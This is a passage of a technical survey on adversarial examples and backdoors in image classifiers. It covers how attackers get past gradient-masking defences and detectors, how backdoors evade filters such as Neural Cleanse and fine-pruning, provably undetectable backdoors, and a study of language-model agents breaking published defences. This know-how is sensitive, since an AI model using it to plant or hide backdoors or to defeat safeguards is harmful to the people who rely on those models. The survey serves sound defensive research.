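A network has to learn scores about 100 times as large to produce sensible probabilities at T = 100. When T is set back to 1, scores that large make the gradient of the cross-entropy loss almost vanish, as in the earlier example of multiplied scores, but the boundaries between the classes stay the same. Carlini and Wagner computed their gradient from the scores before softmax, where it had not vanished, and their attack succeeded on every image they tried.

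In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences accepted at one conference that year and found that seven relied on making gradients unusable to an attacker. They broke six of these completely and one partly. Mądry's adversarial training, one of the two defences that did not rely on this, held up against their attacks.

"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" describes three causes of unusable gradients and a way for attackers to get around each. One cause is a step in the defence that has no useful gradient. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 16. Values of 100 and 101 both become 96, so the gradient is zero and projected gradient descent (PGD) cannot make progress. The attacker can use the real rounding when computing the network's answer but treat rounding as if it changed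 nothing during backpropagation. This method, called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), works because the rounded image is close to the original, so the gradient at one is a good guide for the other.

Other defences use randomness, such as resizing the picture by a random amount, so the gradient differs from one run to the next. The attacker gets around this by averaging the gradient over many runs, as in the attacks on printed objects. The third group runs the picture through a long chain of computations, such as an optimisation loop, which makes the gradient shrink or explode on the way back. The attacker has to rewrite the problem so that the gradient doesn't pass through the loop.

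A tester can often spot masked gradients from results that should be impossible. An attack with many steps should do at least as well as one with a single step, and an attacker who can see the weights should beat one who can't. If the perturbation has no limit, every attack should succeed, since the attacker could replace the whole picture.

Weak tests continued despite these warnings. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen defences from leading conferences, although the designers had already tried adaptive attacks, which are built for a particular defence. Each defence needed its own loss function or its own way around the component that hindered attacks, and an attack aimed at the wrong component made the defence look stronger than it was.

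### Cleaning or rejecting the picture

JPEG compression seems a natural way to remove a perturbation. It divides a picture into small blocks, describes each block as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns, and rounds off the fine ones. Many perturbations consist of such fine patterns. Newer methods, called purification, add noise to the picture and use a generative model to restore a clean version.

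Compression may remove much of the perturbation if the attacker doesn't expect it. An attacker who expects it can use BPDA to compute the perturbation through the compression step, and can average over any noise the method adds. Athalye and colleagues broke a defence that combined JPEG compression with other changes to the picture. Rounding can help the attacker by enlarging a small change. If a defence rounds pixel values to multiples of 16, 103 becomes 96 and 105 becomes 112, so a change of 2 levels becomes one of 16.

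In *Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction*, Evans, Jandu and colleagues (2026) argue that compression can make a classifier easier to attack. In their setting, the attacker perturbs the picture after compression. They sampled small changes to 100 correctly classified pictures and found that fewer of the altered pictures kept the correct label as compression increased. The margin between the correct class and its closest rival also shrank.

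Their most striking experiment changes the order of the two steps for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100. FGSM cut the network's accuracy from 79.3% to 23.4%. Compressing the pictures after the attack brought accuracy back up to 45.9%, while compressing them before the attack brought it down to 8.5%. But the paper's own comparison at equal budgets shows a much smaller effect:

| Budget (scale 0–1) | FGSM | JPEG, then FGSM | PGD | JPEG, then PGD |
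|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 42.1% | 38.2% | 28.5% | 22.1% |
| 0.04 | 22.8% | 19.5% | 0.04% | 0.01% |
| 0.06 | 10.0% | 8.5% | 0% | 0% |

In this comparison, the 8.5% figure is for a perturbation budget of 0.06, at which uncompressed pictures do almost as badly, so unequal budgets probably explain most of the gap between 23.4% and 8.5%. The gap at equal budgets also shrinks as the budget grows, although Evans and colleagues write that it widens.

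They also tested six adversarially trained CIFAR-100 models at 8/255. Compressing the images before PGD lowered accuracy by a further 4.5 to 8.2 points. Compression itself may have caused part of this drop, since heavy JPEG compression alone cut a ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet from 80.1% to 66.3%. The attacker also has to alter the image after it is compressed and before it reaches the classifier. Someone who uploads a file to a website that compresses it can normally alter the image only before compression.

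A detector rejects suspicious pictures without changing the classifier. Feature squeezing, for example, classifies both the original picture and a copy with fewer colour levels or some blur, and rejects the picture if the two predictions differ too much. An attacker who knows about the detector can add its score to the loss and search for a perturbation that changes the label without triggering the detector. Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten detectors in 2017.

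A detector may be hard to use even when nobody tries to evade it. Suppose one picture in 10,000 is adversarial, and the detector catches 90% of adversarial pictures and wrongly flags 5% of the others. Out of 10,000 pictures, it would flag about 501, and only about one of those would be an attack.

### Scores after adaptive attacks

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 adversarially trained models from RobustBench with ordinary ones. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in the comparison classifies 93.6% of clean images correctly, and 75.28% under AutoAttack at 8/255. This model adds a component called MeanSparse to one that Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues trained in 2024. MeanSparse replaces an internal value with its average when the two are close, which removes small variations, including many that an attacker introduces.

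The replacement also has no useful gradient, and RobustBench lists a lower score from an attack with BPDA:

| CIFAR-10 model, budget 8/255 | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack | Lowest known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 94.78% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.04% | 44.04% |
| TRADES | 84.92% | 53.08% | 53.08% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.68% | 73.71% | 73.71% |
| The same model with MeanSparse | 93.60% | 75.28% | 73.10% |

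When tested with the adaptive attack, the model scores slightly lower with MeanSparse than without it. The same happened with another CIFAR-10 model, whose score with MeanSparse fell from 72.08% to 68.94%, below the 71.07% it scored without MeanSparse. On CIFAR-100, RobustBench shows a fall from 44.78% to 42.25%, just below the unmodified model's 42.66%. Bartoldson and colleagues' model is therefore the leading one on CIFAR-10.

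As with MeanSparse, further testing lowered the score of a defence built on differential equations, from 71.28% under AutoAttack to 64.20% once testers added perturbations made on the model it was based on. These components were added to networks that had already been adversarially trained, so their scores stayed high even after the correction. The score of a k-winners-take-all network, which keeps only the strongest internal values in each layer, fell from 18.50% to 7.40%.

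#### More data and larger networks

Much of the real progress since 2017 has come from extra training pictures made by generative models. One method on the ranking has 57.09% robust accuracy without extra pictures and 67.73% with 20 million generated ones, though the two results use networks of different shapes. Bartoldson and colleagues used 300 million generated pictures.

*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* measured how robust accuracy grows with model size, the amount of data and the quality of the generated pictures. Extending the trend, the paper predicted that robust accuracy would level off at about 90%. It then tested people on the perturbed pictures that had fooled its best model and estimated that human accuracy also levels off near 90%. Some perturbations of size 8/255 change a tiny CIFAR-10 picture enough that its original label no longer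 fits, so a perfect score on this test would mean agreeing with labels that people reject. However, the human study was small, and the 90% for models is an extrapolation from scores well below it.

Wang claims a higher score with a newer method, which replaces the last layer of trained networks with a version of the distance-based layer described earlier. The central point for each class now combines a long-run average with an average over the current batch, in which each picture counts towards the class that the old last layer assigns it. Wang reports that adding this layer to the model from Bartoldson and colleagues raised robust accuracy from 74.1% to 76.4% and lowered clean accuracy from 93.7% to 91.9%.

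A small change to a picture can switch the class it counts towards, which makes the scores jump and the gradients unreliable. Wang acknowledges this and tests the method in two other ways. The first computes perturbations on two smoother surrogates, the original last layer and a version that lets each picture count partly towards several classes, and tries them on the real model. The second is Square Attack, which needs no gradients. The reported accuracy is the lowest under any of the attacks. This is a serious attempt at an adaptive test, but the same person designed the defence and the attacks. The test also used only 2,500 images, a quarter of the CIFAR-10 test set, so a gain of 2.3 points is about 58 pictures. MeanSparse appeared to improve accuracy by 1.6 points until someone attacked it with BPDA.

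On ImageNet at 4/255, the top model in Bunzel's comparison has 78.80% clean and 62.12% robust accuracy. It uses MeanSparse too, so an adaptive attack may lower its robust accuracy. The comparison leaves out a stronger result from *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, 2024), which reports beating the previous ImageNet record by 11.4 points with a large vision transformer trained on DataComp-1B, a collection of more than a billion captioned pictures. RobustBench's leader then had about 59.6% robust accuracy, so the new model would have about 71%.

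All these figures are upper bounds, because even strong attacks fail on some images where others succeed. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) compares a new attack that changes a few pixels with the standard ensemble for such attacks. Across several CIFAR-10 models, the new attack succeeded in 455 cases where the ensemble failed, and the reverse happened in 263. Running both would give a lower robust accuracy than running either alone.

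### What robustness costs on ordinary pictures

Papers on robust models rarely say how accurate an ordinary model would have been. Bunzel calculates the difference in clean accuracy, in percentage points:

| Test | Mean against same or similar architecture | Mean against best ordinary model | Ten most robust against best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | −7.6 | −12.0 | −5.9 |
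| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | −3.5 | −7.7 | −5.7 |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ 8/255 | −17.5 | −29.5 | −21.2 |
| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | −8.5 | −17.9 | −13.1 |

The comparison between models of the same architecture comes closest to measuring how much adversarial training reduces performance, because the best ordinary models may also have better designs or more training data. But for 94 of the 184 models in this comparison, Bunzel could not find an ordinary network of exactly the same architecture and used a related one.

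Bunzel's comparison on CIFAR-100 appears to contain an error. It places the top model, with 75.13% clean accuracy, 20.21 points below its ordinary counterpart. That counterpart would have to score 95.34%, which is the figure the paper gives for the related network on CIFAR-10, an easier task. The average loss of clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 is 14.0 points if only exact matches are counted, which is probably closer to the true figure. Every match for ImageNet was exact.

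These losses in accuracy affect every user, whether or not anyone attacks. A classifier that loses 8.5 percentage points on ImageNet makes 85 extra mistakes in every 1,000 ordinary pictures. An owner who rarely faces attackers may reasonably prefer the ordinary model. The newest robust models lose less accuracy, at least on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

### AI agents that break defences

An adaptive attack takes an expert's time, so nobody has attacked most published defences seriously. Carlini and colleagues tested whether agents built on language models could carry out these attacks. An agent receives the defence's code and a description, usually the paper, and has to produce adversarial images that get past the defence.

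To collect the defences, the researchers searched about 612,000 papers and narrowed them down to 211 defences that had public code and differed enough from one another. Most of the code would not run even after a few hours of effort, which left 51 working implementations from 46 papers. They added 24 more from a self-study course, where teachers had rewritten the code to be easy to read.

In the version from March 2025, an agent using Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of the course exercises but 13% of the real implementations. The agent that did best on the real implementations broke 54% of the exercises and 21% of the real implementations. The version presented at ICML later that year reports that the best ensemble of agents broke 87% of the exercises and 37% of the real implementations. The methods behind the exercises also come from the research literature, so much of the difference must lie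 in the code. An agent facing the real implementations has to understand undocumented programs before it can attack them.

The language models could have seen published attacks on some of the defences in training, but giving an agent the attack paper didn't improve its success rate much, so memorisation probably explains little of the result. A successful attack doesn't always refute the paper that proposed the defence, because some implementations are simplified or poorly tuned. All these figures come from models of 2025 or earlier. Agents have become much better at programming since, so the figures are a poor guide to what an attacker could automate now.

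### A guarantee from random noise

Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee that no future attack can overturn. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, build a new classifier g from an ordinary one, f, by adding random noise to the picture many times and taking the most common answer:

g(x) = the class c with the largest P( f(x + η) = c ), where η ~ N(0, σ²I)

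Each value in the picture gets its own normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ. Let p_A be the probability of the most common class and p_B that of the runner-up. Then g gives the same answer for every perturbation with an L2 norm below

R = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) )

Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, Φ⁻¹(p_A) is 2.33 and Φ⁻¹(p_B) is −2.33, so R = 0.25 × 4.65, or about 1.16.

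The formula comes from asking how bad f could be. Of all the classifiers that answer "cat" on 99% of the noisy copies, the most fragile one has a straight boundary at right angles to the attacker's perturbation. Moving the picture a distance r towards that boundary lowers the share of "cat" answers from p_A to

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ )

and in the worst case raises the runner-up's share in the same way, with a plus sign. At r = 1.16, the first share has fallen from 99% to 50%, the second has risen from 1% to 50%, and the answer could change. No other classifier with the same starting probabilities can do worse, so the guarantee holds for any f, including a deep network that nobody understands.

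Nobody can compute p_A exactly for such a network, so the program classifies a large number of noisy copies and calculates a lower limit for p_A that holds with, say, 99.9% confidence. If 100,000 copies all get the same label, this limit is about 0.99993, and the radius is 3.8σ. More certainty requires many more copies, each of which requires a full run of the network. If the copies disagree too much, the program returns no label.

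More noise gives a larger radius for the same probabilities, but it also hides the object. At σ = 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, the typical noise is half the range from black to white. Developers therefore train f on noisy pictures, but accuracy on unperturbed pictures still suffers. Cohen and colleagues certified a correct answer on 49% of ImageNet pictures for perturbations with an L2 norm below 0.5. Such a perturbation, spread evenly over a photograph of 150,528 values, changes each value by less than a third of one colour level.

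The guarantee is much weaker for the budgets in most of the tests above. A change of 8/255 to every value of a CIFAR-10 image has an L2 norm of 1.74, which is outside a radius of 1.16. That radius covers L∞ changes of up to 1.16/√3,072, or about 5/255. For an ImageNet photograph, it covers less than 1/255. A printed patch or a rotated sign usually changes the pixels by far more than any certified radius. The certificate also guarantees only that the model's answer stays the same, even if that answer is wrong. It does not protect against poisoned training data, which needs separate certificates.

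RobustBench excludes random defences from its ranking, but its maintainers name randomised smoothing as an exception because it comes with a proof. Other methods prove robustness under an L∞ budget by calculating the range of scores a network could produce for any permitted perturbation. The ranking includes a five-layer CIFAR-10 network of this type. At 8/255, its developers proved that 32.24% of its answers were correct and could not be changed by any permitted perturbation. Under AutoAttack, 32.64% were still correct, so the network's true robust accuracy lies between those two figures. Its accuracy on unperturbed images was 44.73%.

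## Finding and removing poisoned data and backdoors

An owner who still has the training data can look for poisoned pictures, discard them and retrain. An owner who downloaded a finished model has only the weights and perhaps some clean pictures, and must find the backdoor inside the network or make it harmless. Each method relies on a difference between poisoned and clean pictures, or between backdoored and clean models. An attacker who knows the method can try to remove that difference.

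### Filters that look for outliers

The simplest filter learns what one class normally looks like and rejects anything unusual. Smutny (2025) trained one such filter for each MNIST digit. The filters caught every perturbed digit once the perturbation reached 0.2 to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, a far larger change than most clean-label attacks make. Smutny set the threshold at the average score of clean digits, so the filters also flag roughly half of the clean digits. The filter for 4s gave 1s and 9s higher scores than real 4s, so it would let through 1s and 9s mislabelled as 4s.

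Poison stands out more clearly in a trained network's features than in the pixels. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, argue that a network amplifies the trigger because it predicts the label so well. Their filter works as follows:

1. Train a network on the suspect data.
2. For each class, collect the feature vectors R(xᵢ) from a late layer and subtract their average, R̄.
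3. Find the direction v along which these vectors vary most.
4. Give each image the score τᵢ = ((R(xᵢ) − R̄)·v)².
5. Remove the images with the highest scores and train a new network on the rest.

Suppose a class has 950 clean and 50 poisoned images. The centres of the two groups are 12 units apart, and within each group the features have a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. The gap adds 0.05 × 0.95 × 12² = 6.84 to the variance along the line between the centres, so v points along that line. The overall average lies 0.6 units from the clean centre and 11.4 units from the poisoned centre. Clean images therefore score about 1.4 on average and poisoned ones about 131.

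Tran and colleagues prove that the filter separates the groups if the squared distance between their centres is at least 6σ²/ε, where ε is the poisoned share of the class and σ² is the largest variance within either group in any direction. With σ = 1, a distance of 11 is enough when 5% of the class is poisoned, but the proof requires a distance of 24.5 when only 1% is. A small amount of poison may therefore be harder to find.

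The CIFAR-10 experiments added 250 or 500 mislabelled images with a trigger of one or a few pixels. In one run with 250 images, filtering cut the attack's success rate from 99.8% to 1.0%, close to the 0.8% for a network trained on clean data. In another, 57 of the 250 poisoned images survived the filter, but the rate still fell from 74.2% to 2.0%. Accuracy on clean images stayed between 92% and 93%. But the defender has to guess an upper limit on the number of poisoned images, and the filter removes 1.5 times that number from every class. With a limit of 250, it discards 375 images from each of the ten classes, or 3,750 in total, to catch at most 250 poisoned images in the attacker's class.

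*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) uses a similar idea. It divides the last-layer activations of each class into two clusters and treats the smaller one as poisoned. Both filters assume that poisoned images form a separate group. In *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Li and colleagues found that both worked well against BadNets and one other attack but poorly against four attacks with more complex triggers, including the blended trigger and SIG's wave pattern.

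In *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2023) designed attacks to break the assumption that poisoned and clean images form separate clusters in a network's internal representations. They added the trigger to some additional images but kept those images' correct labels. The network can then no longer rely on the trigger alone and has to combine it with other features, so its representations of poisoned images mix with those of clean ones.

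### Cleaning data from 22 verified images

SAGE, the method of Han and colleagues, starts with a few images whose status the defender knows. For CIFAR-10, the default set contains two verified clean images from each class and two confirmed poisons, all from the suspect training set. A network trained on CIFAR-100 to place images of the same class close together supplies the features. SAGE then estimates the probability that training image i is poisoned:

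ĝᵢ = Σⱼ exp(τ·sᵢⱼ) gⱼ / Σⱼ exp(τ·sᵢⱼ)

The sum runs over the verified images. Here sᵢⱼ is the cosine similarity between the features of images i and j, gⱼ is 1 for a poisoned image and 0 for a clean one, and τ sets how much extra weight the most similar images get. SAGE discards the image if ĝᵢ is at least 0.5.

Because the 20 clean images outnumber the two poisons, an image has to resemble the poisons more closely than the clean images before SAGE discards it. If the image is equally similar to every member of each group, its similarity to the poisons must exceed its similarity to the clean images by at least ln(10)/τ. The paper gives τ as about 13 in one test and 3.5 in another, apparently for the same network, so the minimum gap is about 0.18 in the first test and 0.65 in the second.

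Han and colleagues tested SAGE against a gradient matching attack with 500 poisons and a perturbation budget of 16/255. SAGE removed an average of 897 images, including 480 of the poisons, and reduced the attack's success rate from 95% to 5%. EPIC, a filter that drops images with unusual gradients, also reduced the rate to 5%, but it discarded about 20,000 images, including only 60 of the poisons.

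Clean accuracy fell from 94.9% to 89.9% after SAGE. Losing 2% of the images is unlikely to have caused a five-point drop. Accuracy also fell by four to seven points after every other defence, so the retraining settings probably differed from those used for the undefended network.

They also tested four clean-label backdoors on CIFAR-10, each with 1% of the training set poisoned. The three "Wicked" attacks use existing triggers but select which images of the target class to poison. The table gives the attack success rate:

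| Defence | Narcissus | Wicked-BadNets | Wicked-Blended | Wicked-SIG | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 90% | 94% | 94% | 95% |
| Activation clustering | 4% | 89% | 94% | 94% | 90–95% |
| SPECTRE | 12% | 90% | 56% | 76% | 90–94% |
| Confusion Training | 10% | 81% | 57% | 76% | 91–95% |
| FLARE | 5% | 7% | 10% | 7% | 46–55% |
| SAGE | 13% | 27% | 46% | 34% | 93–95% |

SPECTRE refines spectral signatures by rescaling the features so that poisoned data stands out more. Activation clustering nearly eliminated Narcissus but did nothing against the Wicked attacks. FLARE, which combines activations from all the layers, stopped every attack but left a classifier that was wrong about half the time. SAGE offered the best compromise, though nearly half of the images with the Wicked-Blended trigger still fooled the network.

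The defender also has to find two poisons to start with. Han and colleagues cite a study in which 48 professional annotators missed over 86% of poisons with correct labels. If 1% of the training set is poisoned and inspectors recognise 14% of the poisons, they would have to examine about 1,400 images to find two.

SAGE relies on the confirmed poisons resembling the others. An attacker could make the poisons more varied, though this would make them somewhat less effective. Han and colleagues describe this attack but did not test it, so their results show how SAGE performs against attackers who do not expect it to be used.

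### Unlearning the images learned first

Li and colleagues leave the poison in the training set and change the training. Their method uses their finding that networks usually learn poisoned images faster than clean ones. For the first 20 epochs, the program minimises

E[ sign(L − γ)·L ], with γ = 0.5

L is the loss on one image. While it is above 0.5, training lowers it as usual. Once it falls below 0.5, the sign changes and training pushes it back up. This keeps clean images near 0.5, while many poisoned images slip well below it. The program then isolates the 1% of images with the lowest loss. For the remaining 80 epochs, it minimises

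E[L on the other 99%] − E[L on the isolated 1%]

The second term makes the network worse at giving the isolated images their labels, which weakens the link between the trigger and the attacker's class.

Isolating 1% of the training set can be enough even when 10% of it is poisoned, because each term is an average over its own group of images. In CIFAR-10, the 500 isolated images have the same total weight as the other 49,500, so each isolated image counts 99 times as much as each of the others. If all 500 are poisoned, the 4,500 poisoned images that were not isolated together have only 9% of the isolated images' weight.

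With 10% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, the results before and after were:

| Attack | Success before | Success after | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100% | 3.0% | 85.4% | 86.1% |
| Blended | 100% | 16.2% | 84.5% | 84.1% |
| Dynamic (a trigger for each image) | 100% | 18.5% | 83.9% | 85.3% |
| SIG | 99.5% | 0.1% | 84.2% | 88.3% |
| Turner's attack | 99.8% | 0% | 83.4% | 89.0% |
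| Average of ten attacks | 97.7% | 7.7% | 83.6% | 84.8% |

The comparison somewhat favours the defence because Li and colleagues used random crops, flips and masks, which weaken some triggers, only in the defended runs. On clean training data, the method lowered accuracy by 0.7 points, a small loss for an owner who does not know whether their data is poisoned.

The method assumes that the network learns the poison early and that the trigger leads to a single class. The BadNets exceptions in BackdoorBench show that the first assumption can fail even for a simple patch. The method also fails under heavy poisoning. With 70% of the training set poisoned, the blended attack still succeeded on 62% of triggered images and the dynamic attack on 69%.

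### Reconstructing the trigger

Someone who downloads a model can't inspect its training data, but can test whether any class is suspiciously easy to reach. Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse* (2019), do this by searching for the smallest patch that turns pictures of every other class into class t:

minimise over m and Δ: E[ L( f((1 − m)·x + m·Δ), t ) ] + λ·Σ|m|

Δ holds the colours of the patch, and the mask m sets how fully the patch covers each pixel, from 0 to 1. The last term penalises large patches, and the program adjusts λ so that the patch works on more than 99% of its clean pictures. A clean class usually needs a large patch, while a backdoored class needs one no larger than the attacker's trigger.

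The program repeats the search for every class and looks for an unusually small patch. It computes an index for each patch by dividing the patch's distance from the median size by a scaled deviation, which is 1.4826 times the median of all those distances (the median absolute deviation). A class with a small patch and an index above 2 is suspect. In one run on a backdoored traffic-sign classifier, the median size was 64.5, the scaled deviation was 13.2, and the smallest patch had a size of 16.1, so its index was (64.5 − 16.1)/13.2, or about 3.7.

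Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored models and clean versions of them. The index was above 3 for every backdoored model and below 2 for every clean one. The test identified the attacker's target class each time, but in a face-recognition model with 1,283 classes, one per person, it also wrongly flagged 23 others.

The owner can use the reconstructed trigger to remove the backdoor. Wang and colleagues took 10% of the clean training pictures, put the trigger on a fifth of them, kept the correct labels and trained the backdoored model on this set for one epoch. The attack's success rate fell from 97.4% to 0.14% for the traffic-sign model and to at most 6.7% for the others. Accuracy on clean traffic signs fell by 3.6 percentage points. Training on clean pictures alone left all four BadNets backdoors with success rates above 93%.

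The outlier test assumes that the trigger is small, that it works on pictures of any class and that most classes have no backdoor. On traffic signs, it failed for triggers larger than 14 × 14 pixels, about a fifth of the picture. It also failed when more than 8 of the 43 classes had their own trigger, because although Wang and colleagues could still reconstruct the triggers, none stood out. If a trigger works only on pictures of one class, the model's owner has to search every pair of classes. WaNet, which bends the whole picture slightly, evades the test because no small patch reproduces its effect.

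### Pruning unused neurons

A network often recognises a trigger with neurons that do little on ordinary pictures. To find these neurons, Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg ran clean pictures through the network in *Fine-Pruning* (2018) and recorded the average activation of each neuron in the last convolutional layer. They then removed the least active ones until accuracy started to fall. When they stopped at a 4% loss in accuracy, the attack's success rate had fallen from 99% to 0% on a face-recognition model and from 98% to 35% on a traffic-sign detector.

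They then designed an attack to defeat pruning. The attacker trains a clean network, removes its inactive neurons and trains the backdoor into the smaller network. The attacker then puts the removed neurons back, adjusted to stay inactive. A defender who prunes the network removes these inactive neurons first. The neurons that recognise the trigger are also needed for ordinary pictures, so removing them also reduces accuracy. On the face model, accuracy fell below 23% before pruning disabled the backdoor. This attack requires control of the training as well as the data.

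After pruning, fine-pruning trains the model for a few more passes on clean pictures. These passes change the neurons that clean pictures and the trigger both activate, so they can repair what pruning misses. On the face model, fine-pruning eliminated both the ordinary attack and the one designed against pruning. On the traffic-sign detector, it cut their success rates to 29% and 37%, respectively. Low rates were harder to reach on the detector because any wrong label counted as a successful attack.

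Fine-pruning did less well in later tests. Li and colleagues found that it left an average success rate of 75% across their ten attacks on CIFAR-10, and barely reduced that of BadNets, which stayed at 99.98%. *Marksman Backdoor* (2022) describes an attack that generates a different trigger for each class, so the attacker can choose any label at test time. Pruning lowered the network's accuracy on clean images more than it lowered the attack's success rate. The attack also violates Neural Cleanse's assumption that some classes have no trigger.

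### Repair while the model runs

An owner can also filter incoming pictures without changing the model's weights. Wang and colleagues identified the neurons that respond most to the reconstructed trigger and rejected pictures that activated them strongly. When set to reject 5% of clean pictures, the filter missed less than 2% of pictures containing the trigger on the four BadNets models. It missed 4.3% and 28.5% on two models with a Trojan attack, whose triggers are designed to excite particular neurons.

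*Kill it with FIRE* (2026) introduces a method that tries to recover the correct label instead of rejecting the picture. It assumes that, in at least one layer, the trigger shifts the features in the same direction whatever the picture shows. Suppose a cat gives the features (2, 0) and the trigger changes them to (2, 5). If the method has identified the second axis as the trigger's direction, it can subtract that component and pass (2, 0) to the later layers, which then classify the picture as a cat.

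The method estimates the direction from the pictures it processes, and recovers labels more reliably as it processes more triggered ones. The first few triggered pictures are therefore more likely to be mislabeled. The experiments covered only image models and did not include backdoors that need several directions. A backdoor like Marksman's, with a separate trigger for each class, may need several.

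### A guarantee from a vote

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) limits the damage from poisoned images without trying to find them. The method splits the training set into k separate parts, trains one model on each and returns the label with the most votes. It assigns each image to a part using a fixed calculation on the image's content, so adding or removing one image doesn't move any other. Each added or removed image therefore affects only one model and changes at most one vote.

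Suppose k is 50, and 37 models vote for "cat" and 8 for "dog". An attacker who inserts or removes 14 images can turn at most 14 "cat" votes into "dog" votes, and "cat" still wins by 23 to 22. A fifteenth image could reverse the result. Altering an image counts as removing one and inserting another, so the guarantee covers only seven altered images. It also applies to pictures with a trigger, because it limits how many votes the poison can change on any picture.

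Splitting the training data lowers accuracy because each model learns from fewer images. With CIFAR-10's 50,000 images split into 50 parts, each model trained on only 1,000, and the vote was right on about 70% of clean test images, compared with well over 90% for an ordinary network trained on all the data. Levine and Feizi could certify that the label would stay correct after nine insertions for at least half of the test images. On MNIST, where small training sets are enough to learn the digits, they could do so for more than 500 insertions.

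Splitting the data further adds models to the vote but makes each one less accurate. With 250 parts of 200 images, CIFAR-10 accuracy fell to about 56%, and the number of insertions certified for half of the images fell from nine to five. The certificate is useful against an attacker who can add only a handful of images, since even a unanimous vote of 50 models can't withstand more than 25 changes. The backdoors in Tran's experiments used at least 250 images.

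### Backdoors that no test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that some backdoors cannot be found by any practical detector. Their attacker is a dishonest firm that trains the model for a client. What the firm can hide depends on whether the client can see the weights.

If the client can only submit inputs, the firm can use a digital signature, the kind of code that proves who sent a message, to put a backdoor in any model. The altered model checks whether the faint details of a picture contain a valid signature of the rest of the picture. If they do, the model returns the label the firm chose. Otherwise it answers as the original model would. Only the firm has the secret key, so the client would have to forge a signature to find any input on which the two models differ. The proof assumes that forging one would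 take an impractical amount of computation. A client who could read the program would see the signature check.

Goldwasser and colleagues also hide a backdoor from a client who can see the weights and the training data, but only in simpler models. In one of these, random Fourier features, the input passes through a layer of random weights, and only the next layer is trained. The firm draws the random weights from a slightly different distribution that contains a secret direction, then trains the model honestly. Someone who knows the direction can change the model's answer by slightly altering the input. Telling this distribution from the usual one would mean solving continuous learning with errors, a problem cryptographers believe is hard.

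These proofs rule out a general test for backdoors in models from an untrusted supplier. They do not show that someone who only contributes training pictures can plant an undetectable backdoor, or that one can be hidden in the weights of an ordinary deep network. The model's owner may still be able to neutralise a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser and colleagues show that averaging the model's answers over noisy copies of the input, much as randomised smoothing does, can work if the correct answer changes little under the noise.

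Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, explain why detection is difficult even without cryptography. Suppose 2% of the airplane pictures in a training set have a small watermark in one corner. A photo agency may have marked its own pictures, or an attacker may have added the watermark to plant a backdoor. If the training set is identical pixel for pixel in both cases, a program that examines only the data can't tell which one happened. The network will learn to associate the watermark with airplanes in either case.

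A detector therefore needs a further assumption about how a backdoor differs from a natural feature. The spectral signatures method relies on the backdoor forming a separate group, and Neural Cleanse relies on it being unusually small. The 23 clean classes that Neural Cleanse flagged may have had natural features that a small patch could imitate. A person who knows what airplanes look like has information missing from the data, but this helps only against false labels.

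Khaddaj and colleagues assume the backdoor is the strongest feature in the training set. They measure a feature's strength by how much adding one training example with that feature changes the model's predictions on other examples that have it. Under this assumption, they prove their method finds the poisoned images. The guarantee does not hold if an attacker uses a trigger weaker than some natural feature.
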